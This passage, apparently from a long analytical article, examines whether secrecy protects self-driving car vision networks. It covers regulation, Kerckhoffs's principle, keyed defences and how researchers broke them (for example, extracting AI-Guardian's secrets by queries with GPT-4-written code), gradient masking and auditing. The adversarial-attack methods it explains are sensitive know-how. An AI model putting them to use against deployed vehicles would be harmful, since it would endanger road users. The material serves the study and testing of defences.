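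V stands for the attack's route, C for its complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user has to do something. For physical access, V is 0.20, and the others are at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. The result can't exceed 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore rate every attack that needs physical access to the car's computer as very low, however well the model's weights are protected.

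An adversarial poster doesn't fit these categories well. An analyst rating attacks by route would rate its feasibility very low if they counted it as physical access, but medium if they counted it as adjacent. It scored high in the attack-potential example. Breier and Hou say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility.

Other specialists have criticised the inconsistency. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting expect the recommended methods to give different ratings, even though all conform to the standard (*A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*). Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci cite an earlier study that found the methods "neither equivalent nor interchangeable" and warned of misinformed decisions (*In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*). Greiner, Massierer and colleagues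 (2022) report difficulty rating feasibility realistically and consistently after several months of using the standard at a parts supplier (*A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*).

Analysts can disagree even when they use the same method. Breier and Hou show that an electromagnetic attack on a start-up or update check can receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether the attacker is the first to try it and how much access they have. Published time scales also differ. Pickford et al. and Röttgermann et al. give 4 points to an attack that takes up to six months, while Breier and Hou give 17. That 13-point gap is larger than the most points secrecy can add. Breier and Hou also cite researchers who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value can't express an attacker's effort.

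### What the rules require

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, which number more than 55 according to Costantino and colleagues. The regulation requires manufacturers to run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and reduce those they identify. In the European Union, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all newly registered vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations.

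Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that this assessment must consider. According to Breier and Hou, these threats include the extraction of cryptographic keys, debug ports left over from development and the manipulation of hardware. The annex also lists the extraction of proprietary software and interference with sensors. A manufacturer must therefore consider theft of the program that contains its driving network, but the regulation doesn't assign points to secrecy or treat it as sufficient protection. The listed threats cover an altered road sign less clearly, though the general duty to assess risks still applies.

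ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary safety specification specifically for AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors and weaknesses in AI systems. It is relevant to how reliably a network handles unusual inputs, but it isn't a rule about keeping models secret.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses both subjects more explicitly, but it doesn't apply directly to cars. It requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against inputs designed to make a model fail and against attacks on confidentiality. The Act lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws in Section B of Annex I, which covers products regulated mainly under their own laws. Under the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in those products, though three articles on testing can also apply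 under certain conditions.

An independent guide with the same title, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk obligations on Annex I products. That date isn't a deadline for carmakers to meet Article 15. Similar requirements could still apply to them through vehicle law, because the Act requires the European Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing certain new vehicle rules.

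## Arguments for and against relying on secrecy

UN Regulation 155 doesn't treat secrecy as sufficient protection for a car, and security engineers have distrusted secret designs since the nineteenth century. They accept that every secure system needs some secrets but object to depending on ones that are hard to replace. The dispute over closed driving models is therefore largely about how hard a network's weights are to replace.

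### Kerckhoffs's principle and open design

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. Two concern secrecy. The system must still work if it falls into enemy hands, and its users must be able to change the key whenever they like. He used "system" to mean the tables, code books and machines, and the key was something an officer could memorise.

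His reasons were practical. An army has to give its code books to many people, and any battle they fight in may expose a book. For this reason alone, he condemned the code dictionary the French army was then using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought that three or four hours of secrecy was enough, because orders in war soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for much longer, and that an enemy who has worked out a key can immediately read every later message in that key. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but warned against counting on it during a long campaign.

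In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers, calling it open design. Carlini and colleagues call it a cornerstone of cryptography. Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole design, so that reviewers can examine the design without weakening it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws a more general rule from Kerckhoffs: any secret may leak, so a system should have few secrets, all easy to replace.

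None of this obliges a manufacturer to publish anything. It has to design the car as if attackers already knew everything except the key.

### Can the weights serve as the key?

A manufacturer might reply that its cars already follow the principle, with the architecture as the system and the weights as the key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Two other properties of a good cryptographic key matter for cars: every device can have its own key, and a nearly correct key is useless.

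A computer can make a new cryptographic key almost instantly by choosing random bits, and the new key is unrelated to the old one. Replacing a model's weights, by contrast, requires a training run, and attacks computed on the old weights may still work on the new ones.

Weights also don't normally differ between cars of the same model. Suppose one car in a million ends up with somebody who can extract its network. If a million cars share the network, the chance that at least one of them gives it away is

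$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

and a single extraction exposes them all. If each car had its own secret, the expected damage would be one car. This is Kerckhoffs's objection to the code book, with car owners in place of officers.

An attacker can often succeed with approximate knowledge of a model, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit turns a message into nonsense. The toy sign reader from the first section computes the score 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 1. An attacker who wrongly believes that the weights are 2 and −1 still has the correct plus and minus signs, so the attacker would darken the first pixel and brighten the second, and the reader would miss the stop sign as before. Such errors matter more with real networks, but attacks built with a substitute that read only 67% of ordinary digits correctly still fooled MetaMind's digit reader in most attempts.

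The last test is whether an attacker can extract the secret through queries. An attacker can watch a good cipher encrypt any number of messages without learning the key, but three exact answers were enough to reconstruct the toy reader. Cars resist extraction better than online services because a dashboard shows so little, but that protection disappears when an owner gains control of the car's computer.

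The weights therefore resemble the French army's code dictionary more than its key, because they are bulky and expensive to replace, and every user has the same copy. The weights inside a car are encrypted with a proper key, but it protects only the stored file. Once somebody has decrypted a copy, changing that key does not protect the cars that still run the same weights.

### Defences built on a real key

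Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, tried to defend a network with a secret key. The key is the order in which their system rearranges the pixels of every image before passing it to the network, which they trained on images rearranged in the same way. They assume that the attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and can see the network's outputs, but doesn't know the key and can't observe the rearranged image. They suggest giving each self-driving car its own key.

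The test images were handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to order 784 pixels, so guessing the key at random is hopeless. The researchers attacked the images with the fast gradient sign method and three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that fools the network. The table shows the share of images that the networks misclassified under one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

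| Images and attack | No key, unaltered | No key, attacked | With key, unaltered | With key, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Carlini–Wagner | 1.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Digits, fast gradient sign | 1.0% | 92.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Clothing, Carlini–Wagner | 7.5% | 100% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Clothing, fast gradient sign | 8.6% | 60.6% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

These are large improvements for a modest loss of accuracy. But both attacks were standard ones that nobody had adapted to the secret order, and the researchers left more complex images and attacks that don't use gradients for later work.

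More complex images were a problem. According to *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), rearranging single pixels drastically reduced accuracy even on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Image networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, and this method scatters those pixels. Such a loss of accuracy would be hard to accept in a network that has to detect distant pedestrians. The key is also hard to replace, because a network trained for one pixel order doesn't work with another. Changing a car's key would mean training and testing a new network.

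Nobody seems to have published an attack on this exact scheme, but several later keyed defences have shown weaknesses. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) applies the key within small blocks of the image, which preserves more of its structure. The paper says that conventional attacks fail without the correct key "or a near-correct key". An attacker can search for a near-correct key by starting with a random one, changing part of it, and keeping the change if the network then reads more images correctly. This search would not work against a good cipher, because a nearly correct key does no better than a random one. The *Ensemble* paper adds that attackers can also use black-box methods that need no key, and proposes to resist them by having several networks vote.

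Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to bypass the secret step. Their attacker has the network's weights and training data but not the key. The attacker puts a substitute, h, in place of the secret transformation and trains it to make the stolen network work again:

$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(h_\psi(x)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

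Here f is the network with its weights θ held fixed, x and y are training images and their labels, and ψ is the set of adjustable parameters in the substitute. The attacker never needs to run the real transformation. Once the substitute works, the attacker computes gradients through it and the network together.

Rusu and colleagues report that the bypass attack defeated an existing keyed defence previously assumed to be robust, apparently AprilPyone and Kiya's block-shuffling method. Their own defence uses a 64-bit key when fitting a small network to each image, then passes on that network's internal values instead of the pixels. It resisted the bypass attack better, but that attack still did more damage than the others they tried, and they don't claim that their defence is robust. The result doesn't directly refute Taran and colleagues, who assume the attacker lacks the weights. But if a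 car's model weights have leaked, a secret transformation may offer little protection.

The clearest failure is AI-Guardian, a defense that Carlini (2023) broke in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* soon after it was published at a leading security conference. AI-Guardian covers certain pixels of every image with a secret pattern. Its developers trained the network to give the normal answer without the pattern and a scrambled answer with it, for example "7" for every picture of a 3. The system then uses a secret list to unscramble the answer. An alteration computed without the pattern should fail once the pattern is added. The developers argued that attackers would have to hack the server to get these secrets.

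Carlini obtained all three secrets without hacking anything. To find the covered pixels, he changed one pixel at a time. If the scores stayed exactly the same, the pattern was covering that pixel. This takes 785 queries for an image of 784 pixels. To find the scrambled order, he measured on the public network how easily each kind of digit turns into each other kind, since the training had made the scrambled answers unusually easy to reach. He then adjusted a trial pattern until it reproduced the answers he had already collected. Each step worked perfectly on all 100 networks he trained to test it, and the defence's robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. (The attack relies on exact scores, which a car's display doesn't provide.)

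These failures reflect a general difficulty, which is that the network has to recognise the sign while the image is still scrambled. The scrambling must therefore leave enough structure for the network to use, and attackers can exploit that structure too. A cipher can scramble a message completely because the recipient unscrambles it before reading. Unscrambling the image first would not help the network, because a sticker on the sign would still be there in the restored image.

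Carlini and colleagues do accept one kind of easily replaced secret, random choices made afresh on every run. For example, a car could crop each camera image slightly differently, and nobody could steal those choices in advance. But an attacker who knows the range of possible crops can use the expectation over transformation method described in the first section to design a patch that works on average across them.

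### The case for secrecy

The strongest theoretical defence of secrecy is Pavlovic's *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011). Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will find any practical attack that exists. Pavlovic points out that real attackers are also limited in their ability to reason and program. He proposes measuring separately how much computation it takes to derive an attack from a description of the system, since an attack that runs in a second might take years to invent.

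He illustrates the idea with a bank account containing a million dollars. Breaking into it requires a proof that P ≠ NP, a mathematical conjecture that was unproved when he wrote and carries a million-dollar prize. The thief would have to leave behind a proof worth more than the money. The account's security depends on how hard the attack is to discover, not on a key.

Some everyday protections also rely on secrecy. A child-proof lock usually has no key and works only because a toddler doesn't understand the mechanism. A film on DVD is encrypted, but every disc has to carry the key because players couldn't show the film without it. An attacker only needs to know where to find the key, and most people who buy DVDs don't. Closed driving networks are protected in much the same way, since each car contains both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them.

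On this view, secrecy can be worthwhile even if it is temporary. An attacker has to buy equipment and spend months on reverse engineering, which gives the manufacturer time to improve the network and may discourage people who would vandalise a sign but won't take a computer apart. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely compute gradients, and Carlini and colleagues note that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. If so, a modest obstacle may stop most of the few people who would try.

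Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, agree that hiding a design can make a well-protected system harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out how it functions. But they argue that relying on secrecy as the main protection is risky and can create a false sense of security.

### How far the case holds

If attackers rarely compute gradients, hiding the weights prevents an attack that few people would have carried out anyway. McAfee's strip of black tape, for example, needed no gradient. The argument about gradients is therefore a better reason to worry less about white-box attacks than to give secrecy much credit.

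Secrecy deters unskilled attackers only until a skilled one shares the results. The DVD system's encryption, for example, was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a disc could find the key within 18 seconds. Pavlovic says the published method seemed too obscure for everyday use. The practical threat came from others who reverse engineered the system and built a program that people could use without understanding the encryption. Similarly, someone who buys a finished adversarial poster doesn't need to understand the gradient calculations used to design it.

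AI tools are also weakening the limits on attackers' skill that Pavlovic's argument depends on. Carlini wrote none of the code for his attack on AI-Guardian. He described each step to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, which sometimes turned ambiguous instructions into working code faster than he could have written it. He supplied the ideas, but later models are far more capable.

Pavlovic himself says that obscurity wears out and that defenders have to renew it. He also concedes that reverse engineering is too effective for anyone to rely on its being hard. His measure of how difficult an attack is to invent is still a theoretical sketch, so a manufacturer can't use it to calculate how long a network will stay safe.

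A manufacturer can renew the secrecy of a driving network only by updating its cars, so Kerckhoffs's warning about long campaigns applies to cars that go without updates. Frequent updates may help protect the cars that receive them, but Mobileye and Tesla announced no fix for the older cars that McAfee fooled. People with no motive to cause crashes can also expose the network through the tools they use to unlock paid features.

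The strongest argument for secrecy treats it as one layer of defence among several. If secrecy stops 80% of would-be attackers and the car's other defences independently stop 80% of the rest, 4% of attackers succeed. A leak raises that to 20% for every car that runs the network. In practice the layers may not be independent, since someone who breaks into the car's computer could learn the weights, the preprocessing and the tracking rules together. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how well the other layers perform without secrecy, which it can find out by attacking its own car with full knowledge of the network.

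Pavlovic also suggests that defenders should study their attackers instead of only strengthening their defenses. In his model, a defender who concedes a little to observe the attacker can gain the advantage. A carmaker might do this by recording every sign that one passing car detects and the next does not, then examining the images. This method would work equally well if the network were public.

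### Testing with full knowledge

A black-box attack tries only some of the alterations that are physically possible. If A is the set of all alterations an attacker could make and B is the part of it that a particular black-box attack would try, then

$$\max_{x' \in B} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in A} L(f(x'), y)$$

because the worst case in a set can't be milder than the worst case in a part of it. Resisting everything in A therefore means resisting everything in B, but not the other way round. Carlini and colleagues make the same point when they say that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones.

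A white-box test only approximates the right-hand side of this inequality, because a search that follows the gradient can stop at an alteration that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Still, it finds rare failures far more efficiently than random testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. An attack designed to find failures may find it, and if a powerful attack finds nothing, the system is also less likely to fail by accident. A carmaker therefore has a reason to run the test even if it never expects an attacker to get the weights.

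Surviving a few black-box attacks is weak evidence that a car is secure. Car 1 in the tests by Wang and colleagues resisted all six versions of a stop sign, but those patterns came from two surrogate networks. Patterns from a different surrogate might have fooled it, and the test can't show what would happen if the car's own network leaked.

Running a standard attack program with its default settings isn't enough either. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. For a car that remembers signs, the tester would optimise an adversarial sticker for the distance at which it is least effective, then print it and drive past it. Testing only faint pixel noise would leave printed patches unexamined.

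### When the gradient disappears

White-box tests can also give false reassurance because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes a network's gradient useless without removing the weakness the gradient would have revealed.

We can show this by multiplying the toy sign reader's score by 100, so that it becomes 400x₁ − 600x₂ + 100. The new reader makes the same decisions as the old one, because multiplying by 100 never changes whether a score is above zero. But the original stop sign now scores 40 instead of 0.4, and the probability is so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and gradient are then both zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves both pixels unchanged and the attack fails.

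The reader still misreads the altered image at (0.5, 0.6), with a score of −60. An attacker can find this image by using the raw score instead of the probability, by measuring the output while changing the pixels, or by computing the alteration on the old reader and transferring it to the new one. Carlini and colleagues cite examples of the first two methods being used against real defences, and Papernot demonstrates the third.

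Gradient masking can arise unintentionally in a car's network, because rounding the network's numbers to 8 bits removes its gradient. A manufacturer that attacks only the rounded version might wrongly conclude that the network is robust. It should compute the attack on the unrounded version and then test it on the rounded version, which runs in the car.

Implausible results can also show testers that an evaluation was faulty. A white-box attacker can use any black-box method too, so if a black-box attack does better than the white-box one, the white-box test was faulty. If the attacker can alter an image without limit, every attack should eventually succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with a different one. AI-Guardian's developers reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of an image. Carlini saw this as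 a warning that they had tested the defence incorrectly.

Papernot treats gradient masking as another form of closed design. Like keeping a model secret, it hides information an attacker could use but leaves the network's mistakes in place. He argues that secrecy helps a defender little because an insider may leak the model, a device's owner may reverse engineer it, and anyone who can query it may train a substitute. The first two reasons apply fully to cars, but the third is less convincing there because queries are slow and attacks computed on other networks have often failed.

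### What secrecy costs other people

Secrecy mostly benefits the manufacturer, but some of its disadvantages fall on other people. Hall and colleagues describe how the security profession came to value outside scrutiny. Many companies now invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay for useful reports. Researchers usually tell the company first and publish after it has had time to prepare a fix, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it, and publishing it helps other designers avoid the same mistake.

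Researchers who don't have the network can take part in this only slowly, through road tests like those described earlier. The public may learn little even from successful tests. Because Wang and colleagues agreed not to identify the cars they tested, owners of the model with the vulnerable stop-sign reader can't learn from the study that their car is affected.

Hall and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix what they find. A published driving network might attract many researchers at first but very few by the time the cars using it are ten years old.

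Hall and colleagues also argue that technologies people can't avoid, such as banking and automated decisions about individuals, need public mechanisms for establishing trust. A pedestrian crossing in front of an automated car is in a similar position, because they never chose the car's software or agreed to the manufacturer's terms.

Crash investigation is a more immediate concern. The TU Berlin team that broke into Tesla's Autopilot computer noted in its Chaos Computer Club talk that the protections keeping the code and models from competitors also keep camera recordings and other sensor data from third parties. Those recordings could help investigators establish what the car detected before a crash.

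A manufacturer could keep the weights secret and still give the owner or an investigator access to crash recordings by storing the recordings under a separate key. The recordings also need some protection, since they can show where people have been, as can the deleted video that the team recovered.

### Why manufacturers keep their models closed

Companies have a commercial reason to keep driving networks secret, since a competitor that obtained the weights could benefit from expensive data collection and training without paying for either. Valeo's lawsuit against Nvidia shows how seriously companies take the loss of much less than a complete model. Hall and colleagues list trade secrets among the standard objections to openness about AI, along with privacy and the security of the system.

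Some evidence supports the security objection. Wang and colleagues tested three hiding attacks on public sign readers, and one succeeded far more often with the weights than without them. Publishing a vulnerable network's weights could therefore make some attacks much more effective. The manufacturer couldn't withdraw the weights afterwards, and a fix might take months to reach every car. Openpilot's developers accept this risk, but far fewer people use their software than drive cars from a major brand.

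Both reasons are good arguments against publishing the weights of the driving model in a car already on sale, but they don't justify skipping white-box tests or leaving a known weakness unfixed. They also don't apply to test results, which a company can publish without publishing the network.

### Access for auditors

A manufacturer could let independent auditors test the network in confidence without letting them take the weights away. The auditors could work on the company's computers, or send the company their attack program and receive the resulting patterns. They would then print the patterns and try them on a car bought from an ordinary dealer, so that the company couldn't supply a specially prepared one. Running the same recorded images through the car's computer and the test network would show whether the two match.

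Auditors could also compare patterns designed with the weights to patterns designed on public surrogates, as suggested earlier. They could publish both success rates and keep the patterns confidential until the manufacturer has fixed the weakness. A pattern computed on the real network is a ready-made attack, so it needs the same care as the weights.

UN Regulation 155 already provides part of the necessary arrangement for the car industry. It lets a manufacturer keep some supporting material to itself, provided that the authority can inspect it when approving the vehicle type. But the regulation doesn't prescribe white-box tests of a driving network, and no carmaker seems to have announced that it gives outside auditors the weights for such tests. Most known cooperation with outsiders has followed an attack, as when Tencent's researchers reported their findings to Tesla.

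Confidential audits have drawbacks too. Everyone with access is another possible source of a leak, and the thefts described earlier involved trusted employees. An auditor that the manufacturer chooses and pays may also hesitate to publish a bad result. The approval authority could reduce that problem by appointing the auditor, and keeping the weights on the manufacturer's computers would limit what a dishonest auditor could steal. The public would still have to trust the auditor's account of the test, though other researchers could check part of it by buying the same car and trying the published patterns once a fix was available.
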